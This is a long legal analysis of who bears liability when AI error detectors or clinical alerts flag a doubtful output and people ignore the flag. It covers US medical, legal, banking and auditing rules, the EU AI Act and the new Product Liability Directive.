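Doctors wrongly overrode about 6 of every 100 allergy alerts and about 69 of every 100 kidney alerts. A hospital that counted only overrides would miss this difference because the total numbers of overrides were nearly identical.

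In a lawsuit, a doctor who overrode an allergy alert could say that colleagues do the same and are usually right. A doctor who overrode a kidney alert could also cite common practice, but the hospital's own review would undermine the claim that the practice was sensible. The hospital would also have trouble defending itself if it had seen the review's results and changed nothing.

Inappropriate overrides also appear to be more dangerous than appropriate ones. Adrian Wong and colleagues (2018) followed 2,448 overridden alerts in intensive care and judged about 82% of the overrides appropriate. They found 16.5 actual or potential drug injuries per 100 inappropriate overrides, about six times the rate of 2.7 per 100 appropriate ones. That difference is hard to dismiss, even though counting potential injuries overstates the actual harm.

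Predictive systems can create the same overload. In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan tested a widely used sepsis warning system made by the health records company Epic. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. The system raised alerts for 18% of hospital stays, but only 12% of those alerts were correct, and it missed 67% of the patients who had sepsis. A nurse would have had good reason to be sceptical of it.

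Clinicians seem to trust AI less when patients are critically ill. *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* (Darla, Miltz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 57 emergency and intensive-care clinicians in Atlanta. About 75% said they would trust AI recommendations for stable patients, but only 44% said so for critically ill ones. In interviews, 7 of 11 clinicians preferred alerts that linked to the evidence behind them. The study used mock alerts and did not measure how clinicians respond to real ones.

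### Court rulings on ignored alerts

Rulings on ignored medical alerts are scarce, and two of the most useful concern pharmacies. In *Baker v. Arbor Drugs* (1996), a customer taking the antidepressant Parnate had a stroke after the pharmacy supplied Tavist-D, a cold medicine that can interact dangerously with Parnate. The pharmacy's computer had detected the conflict, but a technician apparently overrode the warning. The Michigan Court of Appeals held that the pharmacy had voluntarily taken on a duty to use the system carefully when it advertised the system as a protection for its customers. The court let the claim go ahead.

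That reasoning would apply to a hospital or vendor that promotes its error detector and then lets staff dismiss its warnings. It applies much less to one that tests a detector in the background without promoting it, because the pharmacy's advertising was important to the court's decision.

In *Happel v. Wal-Mart Stores* (2002), the pharmacy had a customer's aspirin allergy on file and knew that the painkiller Toradol was unsuitable for people with that allergy. The Supreme Court of Illinois held that the pharmacy had a duty to warn either the customer or her doctor. The court stressed what the pharmacy knew about this customer and did not require pharmacists to monitor every prescription for side effects.

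Both cases involved established drug risks that a pharmacist could confirm in moments. A court could distinguish them from a case involving a sepsis alert with 12% precision or an error detector that nobody had tested on medical questions. A flag on the verapamil answer would be closer to the pharmacy cases because the interaction is well documented and easy to check.

### What American regulators and accreditors ask for

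Five sets of American rules or guidance bear on doubtful outputs and ignored warnings.

| | Must the tool show that a particular answer is doubtful? | Must anyone monitor errors? | Must anyone report harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA guidance on decision support (2026) | No, but it recommends disclosing limitations and problems with the input data | No | No |
| FDA draft guidance on AI-enabled devices (2025) | No | It encourages manufacturers to do so | It adds no duty |
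| Medical device reporting rules | No | No general duty | Yes, for certain deaths, injuries and malfunctions |
| Federal rule on discrimination in care tools (2024) | No | Only for the risk of discrimination | No |
| Joint Commission guidance (2025) | No | Recommended | Recommended, voluntarily and in confidence |

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, a category that can include software. Since 2016, federal law has excluded decision-support software that meets four conditions:

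- It does not analyse medical images or signals.
- It displays or analyses medical information.
- It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they do not have to rely mainly on the software.

FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the agency's current interpretation of these conditions. According to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), the revision dates from 6 January and replaces a 2022 version. As guidance, it does not bind manufacturers or courts, but a manufacturer that departs from it risks a dispute with the agency.

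The brain-bleed system is clearly a device, because it analyses images. A drug-advice tool for doctors might not be regulated if it showed the studies or product labels behind each answer. According to CITI Program, a provider of research-compliance training, the guidance calls for validation results, known limitations and a note of any missing or odd inputs. A warning that the tool had no record of the patient's other drugs would be one such note.

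An error detector's score helps a doctor judge an answer, but it probably isn't enough by itself. A doctor who sees "possible error" beside an answer knows to be careful but still can't see why the tool gave it. The vendor could not make an opaque tool exempt just by adding a score, and would do better to combine the flag with a link to the drug label.

The 2026 revision relaxed some of the FDA's policy. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains that the agency now intends not to enforce its device requirements against software that gives a single recommendation, provided only one option is clinically appropriate. The policy does not cover software that predicts a time-critical event. National Law Review notes that the FDA has not explained how it will judge whether only one option is appropriate.

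Time pressure still counts against an exemption. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that the FDA now treats time pressure mainly as an obstacle to independent review, but has not defined "time-critical". A sepsis alert would almost certainly count as time-critical. Software for patients is generally a device, according to CITI Program, so a chatbot that advised the patient directly about Paxlovid could face stricter regulation than one that advised the doctor.

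The FDA's main document on managing AI over its lifetime in software that is a medical device is still a draft from January 2025. Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care* says the draft encourages developers to describe their models openly, test them on representative groups of patients, and monitor performance after sale for problems such as drift, in which accuracy changes over time. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that finalising the draft and drafting guidance on generative AI are among the agency's top priorities for the 2027 fiscal year.

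Generative AI is the type of AI most likely to produce a fluent false answer, and the FDA has barely begun to regulate it. MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that no medical device on the market used it in a regulated way. In August, the FDA had published a discussion paper asking for views on risk, testing and monitoring after sale (FDA, 2026). The agency acknowledges in the paper that false outputs can look authentic to users, according to *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating genAI devices* from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals.

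The FDA's discussion paper would set stricter expectations for systems that act more independently or have a greater effect on patients' health. It also raises the possibility of monitoring both a medical product and the general-purpose model underneath it, as Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach* explains. That could matter for error detectors, because a probe trained on one version of a model may become less accurate when the developer updates the model. But Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) stresses that the paper isn't guidance and proposes no change in policy. By November the FDA had received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

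### Reporting deaths and injuries

The device reporting rules are binding. A manufacturer generally has 30 days to tell the FDA after learning of information that reasonably suggests its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. It must also report a malfunction that would likely cause such harm if it recurred. A hospital has ten working days to report a death to the FDA and the manufacturer, or a serious injury to the manufacturer alone. Hospitals do not have to report malfunctions that hurt nobody, and the rules exempt doctors' offices.

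An ignored alert often falls outside these rules. If the AI correctly flagged a brain bleed and the radiologist overrode it, the device worked and the hospital may see nothing to report. But the rules count user error and inadequate design as ways a device can contribute to harm. If the radiologist missed the alert because the software hid it behind another window, the hospital and the manufacturer should report the injury.

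A wrong answer from a regulated drug-advice tool would be easier to classify. If a patient collapsed after taking verapamil with Paxlovid, the tool may have contributed to a serious injury. If a pharmacist caught the mistake in time, the manufacturer would have to decide whether the answer was a malfunction. The manufacturer might argue that the tool performed as intended because it had specified only 95% accuracy. The FDA would have good reason to resist that argument, since a manufacturer could otherwise avoid reporting dangerous errors by setting a lower accuracy target.

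A manufacturer has 30 days to report an ordinary reportable event once any employee, even a junior engineer, becomes aware of it. A risk score that nobody has read probably doesn't start that period. But once the manufacturer learns of the injury, its report must include relevant information that it already has or could obtain by testing the device. If the detector had flagged the answer about verapamil, the manufacturer would struggle to justify leaving the flag out of its report.

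None of these duties applies to software that the law does not define as a device. If the drug-advice tool met the four conditions for exempt software, neither the vendor nor the hospital would have to report the patient's collapse under these rules, even if the detector had flagged the answer.

### Discrimination and accreditation

A 2024 federal rule prohibits most American hospitals and other providers that receive federal health funding from discriminating based on race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability through their use of tools that support decisions about patients. Since May 2025, providers have also had to make reasonable efforts to find tools that use these characteristics as inputs and to reduce the resulting risk of discrimination.

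The rule does not require a tool to show uncertainty, and it does not cover errors that affect all patients equally. It could still apply to an error detector that works less well for some patients than for others. If a detector caught 70% of wrong answers about English-speaking patients but only 40% of those about Spanish-speaking patients, a hospital that relied on it might be giving Spanish-speaking patients less protection.

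A hospital's duties depend partly on what it knows. The Department of Health and Human Services said it would consider whether a tool's developer had told the hospital about possible discrimination and whether the hospital had a process for evaluating its tools. If the developer had warned of biased results, the hospital would therefore find it harder to defend doing nothing.

The Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, published guidance on AI in September 2025 with the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group. The guidance recommends that hospitals monitor AI tools after adopting them and report safety problems confidentially, for example to a patient safety organisation, which collects reports so that hospitals can learn from each other's mistakes. Hospitals can ignore the guidance without losing accreditation, but a claimant's expert might cite it as evidence of good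 practice.

The Commission has been stricter about bedside alarms. In 2013 it reported 98 alarm-related incidents over three and a half years, 80 of them fatal, and listed staff becoming desensitised to alarms as a common cause. From 2014 its safety goals required hospitals to decide which alarms mattered most, and later to set policies on who could change an alarm's settings or turn it off. A hospital could apply the same policies to an error detector's threshold, but the 2025 guidance does not require this.

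## What do the rules for lawyers, banks and auditors require?

Lawyers must check every authority they cite in court, whether or not a detector has flagged it. Auditors must follow up the anomalies their tools find. The guidance for American banks on checking their models is looser, and its main document excludes generative AI. None of the three groups has a binding rule specifically about scores that estimate how likely an AI answer is to be wrong, so ignoring such a warning matters mainly as evidence that somebody broke a more general duty.

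### What lawyers certify when they file

Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who files a brief in an American federal civil case certifies that existing law, or a serious argument for changing it, supports the brief's legal claims. The lawyer must first make "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". The rule also covers "later advocating" a filed document, so a lawyer who discovers after filing that a cited case was invented can't keep relying on it.

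The earlier law firm example doesn't show that it is "reasonable" for a lawyer to check only flagged citations. Checking the unflagged ones cost far more than it saved, but that calculation included only losses to the firm and its client. It left out the time that opponents and judges spend looking for cases that don't exist, and the damage if a judge relies on one.

Detectors may also miss made-up quotations attributed to real cases, and courts punish lawyers for those too. In *Fletcher v. Experian* (2026), a federal appeals court fined a lawyer $2,500 after finding 21 fabricated quotations or serious misstatements in a brief.

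The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, from July 2024, applies lawyers' existing ethical duties to generative AI. It says lawyers must review AI output, including citations, and correct errors before submitting it to a court. The opinion is advisory, and the association's model rules bind lawyers only in the form each state has adopted.

Opinion 512 is more flexible about other work, where the amount of checking depends on the tool and the task. A lawyer who has tested a tool on a sample of contracts and found its summaries accurate may not need to read every contract in the set. A detector could be useful here, because a firm that had measured the detector's recall on similar contracts would have a better reason to concentrate on the flagged summaries.

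Some courts have added their own rules. Restrepo and colleagues note that the federal court for northern Texas requires a disclosure on the first page of any brief prepared with generative AI. The disclosure covers the use of AI, but not whether anyone read the AI's warnings.

### *Ayinde* and the English courts

The leading English decision is *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey*, which the High Court decided in June 2025 together with a second case. In *Ayinde*, a barrister cited five cases that did not exist. In the second case, 18 of the 45 authorities cited did not exist. The client had found them using AI, and his solicitor relied on his research without checking it.

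The court held that lawyers who use AI for research have a professional duty to check the results against authoritative sources before relying on them. It referred the lawyers to their regulators. It also considered that the barrister's conduct met the threshold for contempt proceedings, but decided not to start any.

The judgment matters for law firms as well as individual lawyers. The court said that managing partners and heads of barristers' chambers must take practical steps to ensure compliance, and that judges at future hearings would ask whether they had. A managing partner who bought a tool with an error detector and let staff turn off the alerts would struggle to show that they had taken such steps.

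The duty in *Ayinde* already applies, and formal court rules may follow. *Lawyers using AI* (Pratt, 2026) describes a consultation on using AI to prepare court documents by the Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil procedure in England and Wales.

### How courts punish invented citations

The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps the best-known public database of decisions about AI-invented material in court filings. By spring 2026 it listed more than 1,000 decisions worldwide, most of them American, and was growing by several a day. Many of the decisions involve people who represented themselves, so the count does not measure how often lawyers make this mistake. It also leaves out invented material that nobody noticed.

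Penalties vary widely. The lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* paid $5,000, while a lawyer in an Oregon case had to pay roughly $110,000 in sanctions and costs. Restrepo and colleagues find that courts tend to impose sanctions when errors are numerous or serious, or when the lawyer responds evasively. They mention a Massachusetts case in which a senior lawyer tried to blame "interns". American ethics rules require supervising lawyers to take reasonable steps to ensure that juniors and assistants comply.

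### When an ignored flag becomes bad faith

In *Mata*, the judge sanctioned the lawyers mainly for bad faith, not for using ChatGPT carelessly. The other side had told the court that it could not find the cases the lawyers had cited. The lawyers did not withdraw them, and when the judge ordered copies, they filed text that ChatGPT had generated. The judge found bad faith because they had consciously avoided signs that the cases were false and had then misled the court.

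In *United States v. Cohen* (2024), by contrast, the judge imposed no sanctions. Michael Cohen, Donald Trump's former lawyer, found three nonexistent cases with Google's chatbot and passed them to his own lawyer, who cited them in a court filing. The lawyer wrongly believed that a colleague had found the cases. The judge called the episode embarrassing but found no bad faith.

Suppose Cohen's lawyer had seen a flag beside each of the three citations, and each flag had a 25% chance of being right, as in the law firm example. If the errors were independent, the chance that at least one case was invented would have been 1 − 0.75³, or about 58%. Filing the brief without taking a few minutes to check those citations would have looked much worse than trusting a colleague.

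Ignoring one flag would usually show carelessness rather than bad faith, since the citation was probably genuine. The case for bad faith is much stronger if the opponent then says the citation cannot be found and the lawyer still doesn't check. The ethics rule on candour forbids lawyers from *knowingly* making false statements of law to a court and requires them to correct any they have made. Restrepo and colleagues say that incompetence becomes a breach of candour when a lawyer learns that the material is false, or is on "strong notice" of it, and relies on it anyway. A lawyer whose vendor hid the flag had no such notice but still broke the duty to check.

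### Telling the client

Under the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 481 (2018), a lawyer must also tell a current client about a material error. An error is material if it is reasonably likely to harm the client, or if it would reasonably lead the client to consider changing lawyers even if it causes no harm.

A flag shows only that a citation may be wrong. If the lawyer checks the citation, finds it false and deletes it, the lawyer normally has nothing to report. If the false citation reached the court, the lawyer will usually need to tell the client, because the judge may distrust the rest of the brief. A firm that discovers its alerts were off for six months should therefore check what it filed in that time. The American opinion does not extend the duty to tell clients to former clients.

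English solicitors have a binding duty to be honest and open with clients when things go wrong. If a client suffers loss or harm, the solicitor must put it right if possible and promptly explain what happened.

### The new guidance for banks

From 2011, American banks followed guidance known as SR 11-7 on "model risk", the danger of relying on a model that is wrong or misused. On 17 April 2026 the three federal banking agencies replaced it with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which the Federal Reserve issued as SR 26-2. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued it with Bulletin 2026-13, *Model Risk Management* (2026).

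SR 26-2 is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It says banks generally validate a model before first using it, which means testing whether it performs as expected and finding its limitations. They then compare its output with what happened and keep monitoring it. If errors keep exceeding limits the bank has set, the bank may need to adjust or rebuild the model. These principles also apply to vendors' models, even if the vendor keeps the code secret.

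Under the old guidance, when staff overrode a model by ignoring or changing its output, banks were expected to evaluate the reasons and track the results. Frequent overrides were treated as a possible sign that the model needed revision. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) lists override analysis and "early warning metrics" among the detailed discussions that the agencies dropped. That is a loss, because counting overrides does not show which were mistakes, as the kidney alerts in American clinics demonstrated.

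SR 26-2 sets no enforceable standards, and the agencies say they will not criticise a bank for departing from it. In a footnote, they keep their power to act against violations of law and "unsafe or unsound practices" that result from poor management of model risk, so a bank that ignored serious warnings about a lending model could still face action.

Another footnote excludes generative AI and agentic AI (which can take actions, such as moving money, as well as produce text) because both are new and changing quickly. SR 26-2 arguably still covers a linear probe that detects a chatbot's errors, even though it doesn't cover the chatbot, because the probe is a statistical method that turns data into a numerical estimate and generates nothing. A bank could reply that the probe is just one component of an excluded system. Either way, SR 26-2's advice to test a model and watch for deterioration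 is sensible for an error detector.

### Has the request for information appeared?

In April the agencies promised that "in the near future" they would issue a request for information on banks' use of AI. They would ask the industry and the public about generative and agentic systems, and the request might lead to further guidance. On 9 July, *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), from the consultancy Charles River Associates, still described the request as planned. The agencies do not appear to have issued it by early December.

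The OCC has meanwhile partly filled the gap on its own. On 4 November it published a framework for its bank examiners, OCC (2026), which it announced in its bulletin *Super Intelligence* (2026). Following a recent executive order, the framework uses "super intelligence" to mean what the government previously called artificial intelligence. It covers generative and agentic systems in ordinary business such as lending, payments and fraud detection.

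The OCC framework suggests matching controls to the consequences of failure rather than to how advanced a system is. A simple agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the framework suggests thresholds and escalation procedures suited to each use. Monitoring may cover rare events that could cause serious harm as well as average performance. Such monitoring would suit error detectors, since a tool that is right 99% of the time can still make a disastrous payment.

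The framework mostly describes what a bank "may" do, and Morrison Foerster stresses that it creates no enforceable requirements. An examiner could ask who reads a detector's flags, but could not cite the framework as a rule requiring anyone to read them.

Other supervisors are asking similar questions. Pape (2026) reports in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* that an umbrella group for state regulators, whose members supervise about 79% of American banks, has published questions and risk tiers for examiners. Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026) report in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* that three leading American regulators have also been asking banks whether they can control increasingly autonomous systems.

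### Rules that still bind banks

Generative AI's exclusion from SR 26-2 does not exempt it from any law, as American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* argues. Banks must still monitor transactions for money laundering, a duty U.S. Bank broke by capping its alerts. They also have strict duties under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, when they refuse credit.

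Under Regulation B, a lender must generally notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. If it refuses credit, it must give the specific main reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. Saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. The reasons must be the ones the lender actually used.

Suppose a bank's credit model rejects an applicant because of missed payments, but the language model writing the letter gives a short employment history as the reason. An error detector flags that sentence, and the bank sends the letter anyway. The applicant may then spend a year fixing the wrong problem.

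Regulation B excuses some notice failures that result from an "inadvertent error", which can include an electronic one. The lender has to show that the error was unintentional and happened despite procedures reasonably designed to avoid it. A bank that routinely ignored its detector's flags would have trouble proving the second point. It would have a better argument if it had checked the flagged letters and missed a mistake in one that wasn't flagged. It is unclear, though, whether an invented reason counts as an electronic error.

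### Supervising brokers

American brokerage firms must follow the rules of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry's self-regulator. Its Rule 3110 requires each firm to have a supervisory system reasonably designed to achieve compliance with securities law. The system must include written procedures and review of brokers' communications with customers. In a 2024 notice, FINRA said its rules apply to generative AI as they do to any other technology.

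If a broker sends customers an AI-written claim that a fund guarantees its returns, the brokerage firm is responsible for the claim. FINRA's oversight reports suggest, but do not require, that firms monitor prompts and outputs and have people check regularly for errors.

Federal securities law also lets regulators punish firms and managers who fail to supervise reasonably. Supervisors have a defence if a suitable system was in place and they carried out their duties under it without reasonable cause to believe that people were not following it. A manager who received weekly reports showing that brokers were sending flagged messages without reading them would probably lose that defence, while a single flag among thousands would weaken it much less.

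### What auditors must do with an anomaly

In *Re Kingston Cotton Mill* (1896), an English Court of Appeal judge called an auditor a watchdog, not a bloodhound. Auditors may trust records that look honest, but if something arouses suspicion, they should "probe it to the bottom". A warning sign can therefore change how much work reasonable care requires.

Current auditing standards require professional scepticism, which means having a questioning mind and assessing evidence critically. Unlike most guidance about AI, these standards are binding. Under the British standard on audit evidence, an auditor who doubts the reliability of information must decide what further work will resolve the problem.

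The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of companies listed in the United States, has a more specific rule. It amended its standards in 2024 to deal with software that analyses large amounts of data, and the changes apply to financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025. If auditors use criteria to pick out items for further investigation, they must consider whether those items:

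- contradict the evidence behind their original assessment of risk
- point to a risk they had missed
- represent a misstatement or a weakness in the company's controls
- otherwise call for a change in the planned work.

Auditors may ask the company's managers for an explanation, but they also need evidence that the explanation is sound.

Suppose a tool examines 500,000 invoices and flags 2,000, but the audit team has time to investigate only 200. The team could raise the threshold if testing showed that the lower-scoring flags were nearly all harmless, or group similar flags and investigate the cause of each group. Reviewing the first 200 and ignoring the rest for lack of staff would be hard to reconcile with the standard.

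Auditors may still need to test the invoices that the tool did not flag. Under PCAOB standards, auditors who select specific items to test cannot project the results onto the remaining items. If the tool flags 2,000 of 500,000 invoices and all 2,000 turn out to be accurate, that does not prove that the other 498,000 are accurate, especially if nobody knows what share of inaccurate invoices the tool catches.

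### When the flag concerns the auditor's own tool

Unlike the invoice flags, which concern the company's records, an error detector's flag concerns the auditor's own tool. If a language model summarises a 90-page lease and invents a right to end it early, the auditor may accept the wrong figure for the company's debts. A flag on the invented claim gives the auditor reason to doubt the summary, and checking the lease would show whether the right exists.

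Auditors' general duties to use reliable evidence and supervise the work still apply when an audit firm using AI ignores internal warning signals, although the PCAOB's 2024 amendments were not written specifically for that situation. In a 2024 staff paper on generative AI, the PCAOB reported that audit firms expected people to remain responsible for work done with these tools. The paper describes what firms told PCAOB staff and creates no new duty.

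The UK's Financial Reporting Council (FRC) published guidance on AI in audits in June 2025. It gives an example of how auditors might use AI and explains how to document such tools, but adds no requirements to the existing standards. An FRC review published at the same time found that the six largest firms did not formally monitor how automated tools affected audit quality. A firm that doesn't measure its tools' mistakes can't know whether its staff are right to dismiss the flags. The lack of monitoring also leaves less evidence of which tools work, which makes it harder to apply the Taskforce's example of an auditor who negligently fails to use AI.

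### The rules compared

The table separates binding duties from guidance where the difference matters.

| | Who must check? | What triggers a further check? | What must they record? | Do the rules mention model uncertainty? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers | Whoever files the document | Filing it, with or without a flag | Some courts require disclosure of AI use | No |
| Banks | The bank, even if a vendor built the model | In guidance, performance outside the bank's limits | Credit applications and notices; guidance encourages records of models and exceptions | Guidance covers a model's limitations, but not doubt about a particular answer |
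| Brokers | The firm and its supervisors | Signs that staff are breaking the rules | Supervisory procedures and business communications | No; FINRA suggests checking outputs for errors |
| Auditors | The audit team, under a responsible partner | An anomaly, or doubt about the reliability of evidence | The work done, and how they resolved important contradictions | Not as a score, but a flag could create the necessary doubt |

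The difference between rules and guidance also affects lawsuits. A client suing an auditor can use the PCAOB standard as strong evidence of what a competent auditor would have done. A customer suing a bank over a flagged AI error will get less help from SR 26-2, because it excludes generative AI and states that it sets no enforceable standard. The bank still could not treat that as permission to ignore the flag, because the agencies decided only what examiners would criticise, and a court would judge for itself whether the bank had taken reasonable care.

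## What must be logged, audited and handed over?

Courts can order a company to hand over its flag logs, but few rules yet require it to keep any. The European Union's AI Act will require logs from high-risk systems, starting in December 2027 for some and August 2028 for others. The EU's new product liability rules have a more immediate effect. If a developer disobeys a court order to disclose its log, the court must presume the product was defective unless the developer proves otherwise.

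### The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems

High-risk systems include AI for credit assessment and hiring, and AI in products that need outside approval before sale, such as many medical devices. A legal research tool counts as high-risk if a judge uses it to research a case, but not if a law firm does. The drug-advice tool described earlier would probably count, because EU law treats most software that informs treatment decisions as a medical device that needs outside approval.

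Under the European Commission's *Article 12*, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life. The records have to help people identify dangerous situations and monitor the system. The article doesn't mention confidence scores or require anyone to install a detector. The appliedAI Institute notes that what to record depends on the system's purpose and risk assessment, and that the Act gives no specific guidance. If the developer's risk assessment relies on a detector to catch wrong drug advice, such as the tool's answer about Paxlovid and verapamil, leaving the detector's scores out of the log would be hard to justify.

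Article 13 requires the developer's instructions to the hospital to state how accurate the tool is, describe known circumstances that could make it dangerous, and explain how to collect, store and interpret the logs. A developer whose detector had exposed a weakness on drug interactions would have to disclose it, but would not have to put a score beside each answer.

A better argument for displaying the score comes from Article 14, on human oversight, which requires that the people overseeing the tool be able to notice anomalies, guard against trusting it too much, and override it. A doctor will struggle to notice an anomaly if the flagged answer looks like all the others. The developer could reply that oversight only has to be proportionate to the risk, and that a link to the drug's label is enough.

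Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, and the developer has to declare the accuracy figures in its instructions. These figures are averages, so a tool that is right 98% of the time could comply even though its detector flagged the answer in question. The article does not require the developer to declare the detector's recall.

Article 26 requires the hospital to follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the tool, and monitor how the tool works. If the hospital has reason to think the tool may endanger patients even when staff use it as instructed, it must promptly tell the developer and the authorities and suspend its use. One flag would rarely give it such a reason, but 50 confirmed errors about drug interactions should.

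The hospital must also keep any logs under its control for at least six months. If the scores are on the developer's servers, Springlex's *Article 19 Automatically generated logs* sets the same minimum for the developer. Article 26 also requires a bank to tell applicants if it uses a high-risk system in lending decisions, but the bank doesn't have to tell them that a detector flagged the result as doubtful.

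Article 72 comes closest to requiring developers to read their logs. It requires the developer to actively collect and analyse data about the tool's performance throughout its life. Stored flags are such data, so a developer that never looked at them would struggle to describe its monitoring as active.

Article 73 requires developers to report serious incidents, such as a death or serious harm to someone's health. A flag alone is not an incident. Developers usually have 15 days to report after becoming aware of the incident, or 10 if somebody died. For medical devices, the Act leaves most injury reports to the existing device rules. Before informing the authorities, the developer must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the cause, so it should not retrain the detector first.

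These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in listed fields such as employment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The National Law Review puts credit assessment in the earlier group and medical devices in the later one. Articles 72 and 73 are in a different chapter of the Act but concern only high-risk systems, so they will have little effect before those dates. A system already on the market by the relevant date is generally exempt until its design changes significantly.

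Regulators enforce the Act with fines. An injured patient can't claim compensation under it, but a breach can help the patient in a product liability claim.

### The new Product Liability Directive

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces rules from 1985. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it covers products that reach the market from that date. A tool first sold in 2025 stays under the old rules unless an update changes it substantially.

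The directive defines software as a product, which avoids much of the doubt that remains in American law. This definition applies whether a hospital installs the software or uses it over the internet. Liability is strict, and a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

The directive gives a much narrower right to claim. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property not used exclusively for work, and loss of non-professional data. The client whose lawyer cited an invented case has lost only money, so cannot claim under it. The directive also doesn't cover discrimination or privacy breaches on their own.

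Those who can be liable are mainly manufacturers, including makers of defective components, and importers. Neither a hospital that only uses a tool nor a doctor who ignores the tool's warning is among them. But a hospital counts as a manufacturer if it builds a tool for its own use or substantially modifies someone else's.

Claims against other deployers therefore depend on national law. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have let courts order the users of high-risk systems to disclose evidence in negligence claims. It withdrew the proposal in 2025.

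### A claim in which the log never appears

Suppose the drug-advice tool first goes on sale in the EU in January 2027. In March a doctor relies on its answer and prescribes Paxlovid to a patient who takes verapamil. The patient's blood pressure collapses, and the resulting injuries cost €80,000 in treatment and lost earnings. The patient sues the developer.

Under Article 9 of the directive, the patient must present enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. A saved copy of the answer, the drug's label and the medical records should be enough. The court can then order the developer to disclose relevant evidence it has, limited to what is necessary and proportionate. A sensible order would cover the score for this answer and the flags on other answers about drug interactions, but not every conversation with the tool. The court can also require the developer to present the log in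 a form the patient's lawyers can understand.

If the developer doesn't produce the log, Article 10 requires the court to presume that the tool was defective. The patient still has to establish that the defect caused the injury, because the presumption doesn't cover causation.

A separate presumption of causation applies if the product is defective and the harm is of a kind that the defect typically causes. This is hard to apply when the defect is itself presumed, because the missing log might have revealed any of several faults. The patient should therefore define the defect from the start as a tendency to miss dangerous drug interactions without warning the doctor. A collapse in blood pressure is a typical result of missing this interaction. If the technology still makes causation excessively difficult to prove, the court must also presume it once the patient shows that it is likely.

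The developer can rebut these presumptions. Proof that the doctor wrote the prescription before reading the answer, for example, would defeat the claim. Blaming the doctor for not checking would help the developer less, because under Article 13 another party's mistake does not reduce what the developer owes the patient. The developer would have to pay the €80,000 and then seek a contribution from the hospital under national law.

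Article 11 provides several defences, but they fit this case badly. A manufacturer can usually escape liability for a defect that arose after the sale, but not if the defect comes from software that it still controls. It can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time. Under the directive's recitals, that knowledge means the most advanced accessible knowledge, not what the company actually knew, so a company cannot defend itself by showing that nobody there read the log. Some countries may also restrict or exclude this defence.

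The developer's best argument is probably that the patient was harmed by information, which the recitals say is not a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled against a reader who had followed an Austrian newspaper's advice to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes, holding that the inaccurate advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A chatbot's answer resembles that advice, but the newspaper only printed what a columnist had written, whereas the AI tool generates the answer. The recitals also expressly treat AI systems as products that can cause damage by running. I think the patient has the better argument, but no court has decided the point under the new directive.

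The result could be different if the developer had deleted the log before anyone complained. Article 9 covers evidence "at the defendant's disposal", and a deleted log may not be. The AI Act sets a minimum of only six months for keeping logs, but the patient has three years to sue after learning of the injury, the defect and who is responsible, usually within ten years of the product reaching the market.

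If the law required the tool to keep a log and it could not, the patient could rely on another presumption of defectiveness, which applies when a product breaks mandatory safety rules. The recitals give a missing logging function as an example. For medical devices, however, the AI Act's logging duty does not start until August 2028. Until then, a developer that kept no log might avoid both presumptions, unless another safety rule required a log.

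### Discovery in American courts

The US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure already cover AI logs. Each side can demand relevant electronic records that the other possesses or controls, if the demand is proportionate to the case. The rules apply to negligence claims against hospitals and law firms as well as product claims, so they reach deployers that the EU directive leaves out.

In the invented-citation case, the vendor holds the score. If the law firm has a contractual right to its logs, a court may well decide that the firm controls them and must obtain them. Otherwise the client can subpoena the vendor. The client should ask for the score, the threshold at the time, records of whether the tool displayed a flag, and any tests of the detector on legal citations. A demand for every score the vendor has ever recorded would probably fail as disproportionate.

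A company can normally delete logs on a routine schedule until it reasonably expects a lawsuit. It then has to preserve relevant evidence, which usually means suspending automatic deletion. Suppose the drug-advice vendor deletes scores after 90 days. The tool gives its wrong answer on 1 March, and the patient's lawyer writes to the vendor on 1 April. If nobody stops the deletion, the score will be deleted on 30 May, and the vendor will have broken its duty to preserve evidence.

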